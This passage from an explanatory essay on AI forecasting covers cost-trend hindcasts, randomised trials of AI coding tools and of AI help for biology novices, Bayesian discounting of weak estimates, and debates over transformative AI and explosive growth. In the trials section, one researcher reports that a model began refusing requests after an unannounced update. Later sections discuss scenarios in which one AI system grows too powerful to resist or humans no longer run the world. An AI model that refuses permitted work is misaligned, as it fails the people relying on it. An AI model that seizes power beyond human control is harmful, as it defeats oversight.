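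K √(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, as in most of the tests, and K = 0.10, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks (× K²) | Variance from the misjudged trend (× K²) | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | factor of 2.7 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, apparently because years of fast or slow improvement tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at almost every horizon up to 20 years. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though there was less data. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically.

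This tests the method on data the forecaster had not seen, but the choice of technologies makes it look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Products that never reached the market have no cost record. The error rates therefore apply to technologies already on the market that keep improving.

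To forecast the price of solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, a trend of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. For 2030, 17 years later, the middle forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

The simple formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76, and allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to about 1.03. Two such errors in either direction give a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. For the price in 2030 to be at least as high as it was in 2013, it would have to be at least 1.7 / 1.03 = 1.65 typical errors above the middle forecast, and the chance of that is about 5%. Without the other technologies, there would have been no way to tell whether that 5% was reliable.

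The same paper also extrapolated the growth in solar energy production and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. It gave no error range for that figure and warned that production seems more likely than cost to deviate from exponential growth. Solar still supplies far less than 20% of the world's energy.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later tested a different rule on 51 products, one that links cost to production instead of time. Under this rule, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern researchers have noticed in many products since a 1936 study of aeroplanes. The rule predicted costs about as well as the simple trend did. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years,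 so a forecaster can't tell the two rules apart.

Forecasts based on production and forecasts based on time differ when someone intervenes. If production itself lowers costs, a government that orders twice as many solar panels will make them cheaper sooner, but if costs depend only on time, the order won't affect them. Forecasts that came true while production grew steadily can't show which explanation is right. Lafond and colleagues also assumed that the forecaster knew future production, which a real forecaster would not.

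### From costs to unprecedented events

Past data can give an error rate for a forecast of an event that has never happened. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar power that cost a third as much in 2013 and isn't getting cheaper. If the price of solar modules falls by about 10% a year, it will take ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11 years to match the rival's, so there is an even chance that solar is cheaper by 2024. The error formula gives the chance for any other year. It can be used even though solar had never been cheaper than this rival, because the forecaster knows exactly what price solar has to reach.

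Part of Cotra's forecast of transformative AI works in the same way. It depends on the falling price of computing, and the hindcasts included transistors and memory chips. With the 37 years of data on memory chips, the typical error after 20 years is about 18-fold, or a little over six years of progress at the average rate. The forecast also requires an estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model, and Cotra's lowest and highest anchors for that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Hindcasts can't narrow that range because nobody has trained such a model.

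METR's time horizons have a similar gap, because nobody knows how long a horizon would be long enough to automate research. The data are also limited, beginning only in 2019. In the formula for costs, error in estimating the trend becomes the larger source of error when a forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past. If time horizons behaved like costs, which nobody has shown, this would happen for forecasts beyond about 2033. Forecasters of human extinction don't even have an agreed quantity whose trend they could extend.

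## Experiments that test parts of a forecast

Researchers can't run a trial of whether AI will transform the world by 2040, but such a forecast usually depends on several claims, some of which are about the present. For example, a forecaster might expect AI tools to speed up software developers, faster developers to speed up AI research, faster research to produce much better AI, and better AI to change the economy. Researchers can test the first claim now by letting developers use AI on some tasks but not others.

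Testing one link can only do so much for the whole forecast. If all four links have to hold, then

P(forecast) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability that a link holds if the earlier ones do. With every link at 50%, the forecast has about a 6% chance of coming true. A trial that made the first link certain would double this to 12.5%, but couldn't raise it further. A trial that refuted the first link would reduce the chance to zero, unless the same outcome could come about in another way or better AI could make the link hold later.

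### AI tools and experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested the first link for METR. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each one took.

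The researchers randomised tasks, not people, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. Otherwise, a trial with only 16 people would have had little chance of detecting an effect. The developers also described each task before it was randomised, so AI couldn't make them look more productive by generating more code, as it could in some earlier studies that counted lines of code or numbers of changes.

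When developers could use AI, their tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), though almost everyone had expected AI to shorten them. The table shows the forecasts and the result in minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
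| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, and screen recordings suggest that they worked without it about a sixth of the time. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, much as the net trials measured the effect of living in a village that got nets. Because using AI was optional, developers who could tell when it would help them should not have been slower at all. In the recordings, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

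The evidence for a slowdown is weaker than the evidence that nets save lives. The developers knew when they were allowed to use AI and reported their own times, whereas the net researchers counted deaths. The confidence interval also nearly reaches zero. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap this large about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a limit of 0.5% for new causal claims, which this result would not meet. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger. They believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, but even the end of the interval most favourable to AI is a 2% increase.

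Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their results to other software work. They found evidence that AI helped less because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large. They thought it might still save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

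METR considered these figures unreliable because more and more developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which now paid $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without it.

Suppose that all of a developer's tasks take the same time without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If she holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, it will help on only a third of the tasks she submits, and the trial will measure a saving of about 17%. Random assignment can't correct this, because she withholds the tasks before they are assigned. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than measured,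 but doesn't know by how much.

Bed net researchers also lost their untreated comparison group, because they could no longer withhold nets. In the AI trials, the difficulty is that participants won't give up AI. One of METR's ideas is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make the people who rely most on AI even harder to recruit.

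Surveys avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answers were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two figures differ partly because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the developers in the first trial had misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

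Company records are another source of evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated under several standard economic models that AI coding tools must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and each model gave this result. The eightfold rise was measured, but Kwa also had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

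### AI help for novices in a laboratory

Some forecasts of catastrophe from AI include the claim that it will help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. The Active Site trial mentioned at the start tested part of this claim. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

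Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI had no effect, because the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

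The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. But far fewer people succeeded than they had assumed. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The usual approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance:

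(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.123 × 0.877) / (0.123 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% one-sided test and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The trial had about a quarter of that number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, recommends stating clearly what an experiment has too little power to show.

The researchers also combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. In this model, the estimated success rate on a typical task is 1.42 times as high with AI as without it. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) Under the model, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps on such a task. This estimate uses more information than the main result, but the researchers had not planned the analysis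 in advance, which makes it weaker evidence.

The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because a person who gives up early in a task also misses all its later steps. Together, the results suggest that the AI of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and they are evidence against a fivefold increase in success.

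### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the sequence, but only four did. The forecasters therefore overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but the trial did not rule out the 2.25-fold increase they expected (27/12), which is inside its confidence interval. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

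Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median was 0.7% for the case where a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it.

A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk. Researchers can test whether AI has such an effect by repeating the trial. To get from that effect to the risk of an outbreak, the forecasters had to judge who would want to cause one, what else those people would need and how well others could stop them.

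### How the evidence ages

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were out of date. The AI group had also received two new models during the eight-week study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had experience of such studies. One had noticed a model starting to refuse requests after an unannounced update. The researchers also pointed out that repeating a trial with a new model means recruiting new participants, who by then have had more practice with AI, so the second trial differs from the first in its people as well as its model.

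The trials of nets are more than twenty years old, but their results are much less outdated than the AI trial's. The main change has been insecticide resistance, which researchers can measure and allow for in their estimates. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much better new models do on written biology tests and raise the trial's estimate accordingly. But the models in the trial already did well on such tests and gave novices only modest help, so nobody knows how much more help to expect from a model with higher scores. Old net trials probably overstate what the same nets would do today, whereas old AI trials probably understate what newer AI can do.

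The 19% slowdown applied to the AI tools of early 2025. The finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them may outlast those tools, because it is partly a fact about people.

The participants also differ from the people who worry policymakers. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit actual attackers and have to use students or professionals instead. A determined group might have more skill, money and time than students who come in for four hours a day over eight weeks, but it would have to set up its own laboratory, while the students were given a fully equipped one. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the danger. It also measured an average effect, while a policymaker may be more concerned about a few unusually capable people.

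One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a trial can show how well people do with AI now, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they will do after several years of practice with it. Repeating a trial with each new generation of models would reveal a trend, but forecasters would still have to extend it, with the same difficulties as any other trend. Parry's forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

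The table divides two forecasts into links. One forecast is of rapid AI-driven change, and the other is of an outbreak made more likely by AI. A link is marked "tried" if researchers can test it by random assignment, "measured" if they can only observe it, and "judged" if they have to rely on argument and opinion.

| Link | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI models can complete longer tasks | Measured | Time horizons, mostly for software tasks |
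| AI speeds up developers on a given task | Tried | 19% slower in early 2025; probably faster since, by an unknown amount |
| Faster work on tasks makes researchers more productive | Measured, with a model to interpret the figures | Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code; METR's survey |
| More productive researchers speed up AI progress | Measured, with much judgement | METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace |
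| Faster progress leads to AI that can replace researchers | Judged until it happens | Extended trends; expert forecasts |
| Such AI transforms the economy | Judged until it happens | Analogies with past technologies; expert forecasts |
| AI helps novices with laboratory work | Tried, with stand-ins for the people of concern | Modest help at most from the models of mid-2025 |
| That help makes a large outbreak more likely | Judged | Median forecast for 2028 of 0.2% after the trial |
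| Governments and companies prevent the harm | Judged; single safeguards can be tried | No trial of the overall response is possible |

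## How much to discount a weakly supported estimate

Suppose a donor compares two uses of $1 million. GiveWell's figures for Ituri imply that nets would save about 270 lives. An advocate of AI safety research estimates that it would save 100,000, by multiplying a chain of guesses, many about links that researchers can judge but not measure. If the donor takes both numbers at face value, she should fund the research. In 2011, Karnofsky argued that taking such estimates at face value is a mistake, even if the person making them is honest and as likely to guess too low as too high.

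### The Bayesian adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three online reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The new restaurant has the higher average, but three good meals are weak evidence about the next one. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, deals with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score. If the average restaurant gets 3.7 stars, the same method gives

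new restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.7) / 13 = 4.0

older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.7) / 210 = 4.7

The imaginary reviews are a prior. They affect the estimate a great deal when there are few real reviews and hardly at all when there are many.

Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out for GiveWell. It treats an estimate as the true value plus a random error, and assumes that both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The adjusted mean is then the average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

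adjusted mean = (μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and s is the standard deviation of its error. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this becomes x / (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 then shrinks as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
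| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula shows why. Averaging ten independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, reduces the error variance from 100 to 10, so the adjusted mean rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With a hundred such estimates it reaches 5. But if half of each estimate's variance comes from an error they all share, even a thousand estimates can't raise the adjusted mean above 10/51, or about 0.2. The AI 2027 team's calculations of November 2026 also shared a source of error.

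Karnofsky thinks that people who see the problem usually make too small a correction. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities, defended a deworming charity by arguing that even if it wasted 26% of its money, a year of healthy life would cost $4.60 instead of $3.40, which was still excellent. But the $3.40 came from the published estimate that GiveWell later found to be almost a hundred times too low. Crouch had allowed for waste but not for an error in the estimate. GiveWell's later discount of 87% on deworming's income effect is closer to the size of correction Karnofsky had in mind.

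Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He wrote that someone who ignores the quality of estimates would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if she had guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives. If donors ignored quality, charities would also have no reason to publish details that might lower their estimates.

### Pascal's mugging

The most extreme case is called "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven is a reason to believe in God. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, summarises a version by Nick Bostrom. A mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but if he gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the mugger only has to offer more than a trillion times the wallet's value. Balfour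 describes another mugger, who makes the same kind of offer using research on extinction risks and humanity's long-term potential.

Karnofsky's answer is that a claim with nothing behind it has an error about as large as the claim. Suppose somebody says that an action is worth X, measured in standard deviations of the prior, but the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Setting s = X in the formula gives

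X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5 after the adjustment, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, a larger claim is worth less than a smaller one, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

People who disagree with Karnofsky often say that a claimed value of X is still worth 0.0001X even if the claim is 99.99% likely to be wrong. If X is a million, this gives 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives one millionth. The results differ so much because they keep the 99.99% fixed however large the claim is, whereas under a normal prior the probability of a true value that large falls much faster than the claim grows.

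GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extended the model to cases where the error in a charity's estimate grows in proportion to the estimate. As the estimate increases, the adjusted value first rises and then slowly falls. Karnofsky concluded that a donor could reasonably set a minimum estimate and, among the charities that exceed it, prefer the one with the best evidence over the one with the highest estimate.

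### The optimiser's curse

A donor who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) credits Smith and Winkler with first describing this effect formally, in 2006. They called the difference between an option's expected and actual value "postdecision surprise".

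Suppose ten charities would each save 10 lives with a given sum, and an evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will average 14.6, though all ten charities are equally effective. A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate is selecting for luck, and the expected overestimate grows as she compares more charities. With a hundred charities, the highest estimate will average 17.5.

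The highest estimate also tends to be one of the rougher ones. If five of the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other five a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the careful ones will be about 1.2 too high on average and the highest of the rough ones about 5.8 too high. Someone who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one that nobody has measured well. The same bias affects the estimate for bed nets, since GiveWell picked them from many programmes, but that estimate is less uncertain.

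Adjusting every estimate towards a prior before choosing would remove the optimizer's curse if the prior were right. Coverage Critic doubts that donors can do this in general, and argues against expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

### Where the adjustment can go wrong

Karnofsky's results depend heavily on the normal distribution. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the estimate barely overlap in one of the examples, shown in the middle row of the table, where both have a standard deviation of 1. If the model were right, an estimate so far from the prior would occur about once in a trillion times. A donor who sees one should suspect that her prior or the stated error is wrong rather than simply settle on 5. The objection doesn't apply to the bottom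 row, since an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 will often be 10 away from the truth.

Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, a charity seven standard deviations better than average should be rarer than one in several hundred billion, so a donor with that prior would have dismissed vaccination. Karnofsky noted that one can apply the formula to the logarithm of a charity's value instead. If charities typically vary by a factor of ten, and a claim of 10,000 times the usual value could itself be wrong by a factor of ten, the median estimate after adjustment is 100 times the usual value. The charity still looks outstanding after this 99% discount.

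Some quantities, such as the sizes of cities, have even fatter tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the probability that a charity saves at least x lives per $1 million is (10/x)^1.5. Under this power law, multiplying x by 100 always makes the probability 1,000 times smaller. For comparison, suppose a normal prior with mean 0 gives the same probability of saving at least 1,000 lives.

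| | Claim of 1,000 lives | Claim of 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the normal prior | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 10^20,000 |
| Probability under the power law | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected lives under the power law, with evidence 1,000 times likelier if the claim is true | 500 | 100 |
| Expected lives under the power law, with evidence 100,000 times likelier if the claim is true | 990 | 9,100 |

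The last two rows treat each claim as either true or worthless. In the right-hand column, for example, evidence of strength 1,000 raises odds of one in a million to one in a thousand, so the claimed 100,000 lives become an expected 100. At that strength the smaller claim is the better bet, as Karnofsky would expect, but if the evidence is a hundred times stronger, the larger claim is much the better bet. Under the normal prior, no evidence that anyone could realistically collect would make the larger claim the better bet.

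With an even fatter tail, the mugger's argument would work again. If the probability were (10/x)^0.5, a claim a hundred times larger would be only ten times less likely, so its expected value would keep rising as the promise grew. Karnofsky agreed that the crucial question was whether the probability falls faster than the claim grows. He thought it does for any reasonable prior, but this was an intuition, which he defended partly by pointing to the strange results that would follow otherwise.

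The choice of reference class is just as hard to justify. The prior for a deworming charity might be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity, and nobody knows any of these averages. The result also depends on how much the members of the class vary. If the standard deviation of the prior is 3 instead of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.8 instead of 0.1. Karnofsky preferred to rely on his gut, which he thought took in more information than any formula he could write down, but he admitted that this can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

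A donor can also discount the same weakness twice. GiveWell's estimate for Ituri already includes several deductions for weak evidence. If somebody has correctly adjusted an estimate from 10 to 5, the 5 needs no further discount for the same weakness. A reader who mistakes it for a raw figure with an error of 1 will cut it again, to 2.5.

The answer to the mugger depends on the error being as large as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, an estimate of X would be worth X/2, which grows without limit. But big stakes do not always mean big errors. Suppose that asteroids large enough to kill everyone hit the Earth once every 100 million years, and that for $100 million astronomers could find any such asteroid due in the next century in time to deflect it. With 8 billion people alive, the survey would avert 8,000 expected deaths, at $12,500 each. The chance of an impact is only one in a million,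 but astronomers can estimate it from observations, so this estimate is much better supported than the mugger's promise.

In 2013 Karnofsky replied to critics that the chance of an enormous benefit neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is good. His adjustment rules out a charity whose only argument is the size of the stakes, but not one that makes a strong case for its likely impact. Yudkowsky had told colleagues who worked on AI risk to stop using arguments from small probabilities of large effects. He thought they should not bother if they could not argue for at least a medium probability. Both men rejected arguments that rest on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, but they disagreed about whether the case for work on AI depends on such an argument.

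### The burden of proof for transformative AI

Karnofsky took up that question in 2021. He thinks that people who call a forecast too wild usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the vast number of start-ups that never became that successful. He then looked for similar objections to his own forecasts, which gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

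Counting centuries gives the smallest prior. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. He gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it arrived, he thought there was at least an even chance that it would soon lead to a world that humans no longer run, and at least an even chance that such a world would produce a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying two-thirds by one-half twice gives about 17%. But humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

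Karnofsky replies that if the future is that long, we would be among the very first people, living when a lasting civilisation would begin. If people have a 10% chance of launching one within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that chance to 15% still takes evidence that is about 180 times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it isn't. As evidence, he points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that growth can't continue at the current rate beyond about 80 more centuries. These facts make the present unusual, but he doesn't work out whether they amount to a factor of 180.

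A prior based on how long people have been trying to build AI is much larger. Davidson's calculation from elapsed effort, which gave about 8% by 2036, rises to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from 20% to two-thirds requires evidence that is only eight times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. Progress in AI since 2021 could plausibly provide that evidence.

Economic history is harder to interpret. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and at 3% it doubles about every 23 years. Transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more, which would double the economy at least once a year. Karnofsky found this difference a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and in one model that extends the long trend, growth becomes explosive between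 2043 and 2065. He treats this as a reason not to assume steady growth, but not as a forecast, because the model does not fully fit the industrial revolution. It also leaves out the tendency of richer people to have fewer children, which could slow growth unless machines replace workers.

The remaining objections are that technologists have always overhyped AI, that most people who call their cause supremely important are wrong, and that no body of experts supports the claim. Karnofsky answers the first with Muehlhauser's history of AI predictions. He rejects the other two as too general, because they would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't. That is true, but these objections would also lead people in every other century to the right answer. His reply is a reason to look at the evidence before applying them, but it is no reason to believe that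 this century is the most important.

Karnofsky makes a good case that transformative AI this century shouldn't be given a tiny prior probability. His case for the larger claim, that this could be the most important century, is much weaker. The reports he relied on for his arguments about elapsed effort, growth and hype all came from his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, which he disclosed.

### Thorstad on explosive growth

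In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and says that such a claim needs strong evidence, not just consistency with the laws of physics, before anyone gives it much credence.

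Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then slow down. A 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the world's population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times as fast. Chip makers are also approaching limits set by heat, cost and the size of atoms.

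His main example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as much research. Over about 21 doublings, that means each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. Suppose that AI did the research, and that each doubling of its ability also doubled its monthly research output. Each doubling would then take 1.15/2, or about 57%, as long as the last. Harder ideas alone would therefore prevent an explosion only if a doubling of ability added less than 15% to research output.

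Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced the following year, is such a measure, at least for software tasks.

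Thorstad also finds the existing arguments for an intelligence explosion too weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability have large effects, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's model assumes that AI doubled in ability every 18 months without any increase in research effort, which the record of Moore's law contradicts. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is better evidence than either. It shows that AI can speed up its own development, which Thorstad had not denied, but not that the acceleration will last through many further doublings.

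Thorstad and Karnofsky can both be right. Karnofsky's transformative AI only has to automate research, and Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines will approach human intelligence. He disputes the step in the best-known argument for catastrophe where one AI system becomes so powerful within days or months that nobody can resist it. Without that step, people who warn of catastrophe have to explain how less powerful systems could overcome all opposition, and why work done today would still be useful if the danger is far off.

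### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Supporters of work on extinction risks sometimes answer that the strong claims need not be likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell writes that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that the 1% itself needs an argument. He gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless incompatible stories about the far future are possible, so most must have tiny probabilities.

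Thorstad mainly criticizes the "time of perils" hypothesis, which many estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on. Under this hypothesis, the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe is high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century, but will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less and stay there for a million years or more. If the risk stayed high, preventing one catastrophe would gain little, because another would soon follow. Thorstad thinks the probability that all these claims are true might be far below 1%. He adds that defenders can appeal to a small chance of an enormous payoff only a few times. Five independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, have a combined probability of 1 in 10 billion, which greatly reduces the expected value of even an enormous payoff.

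Chappell answered in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He had a point about an earlier paper, in which Thorstad called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive". An inconclusive argument can still justify a 1% probability, which may be enough. But the dispute is then whether the probability is nearer 10⁻² or 10⁻¹⁵, and neither has shown which. Donors who count only people alive today can avoid this dispute, because for them a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people is bad enough whatever happens in later centuries.

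### Sequence and cluster thinking

In 2014, Karnofsky described two ways of making a decision under this kind of uncertainty. In sequence thinking, one breaks the question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows from combining them. In cluster thinking, one looks at the question from several perspectives, considers which decision each supports, and limits the weight given to any perspective that is uncertain.

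For the donor with $1 million, the advocate's chain of guesses favours AI research by a factor of about 370. The poor record of projects without feedback favours nets, as does a general suspicion of arguments with strange conclusions. AI researchers gave a median 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, which favours taking AI seriously. If she thinks in sequence, a factor of 370 is likely to decide the matter and a factor of a million certainly will, but if she thinks in clusters, a factor of a million from one shaky calculation counts for little more than a factor of ten, so the mugger's offer fails here too.

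Karnofsky considered sequence thinking better for generating ideas and finding out where people disagree, and cluster thinking better for making the final decision. The drawback of cluster thinking is that nobody else can check the weights a person uses. Two cluster thinkers with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions, and neither can point to the step where the other went wrong. Cluster thinkers will also be slow to act on an unusual argument that is correct.

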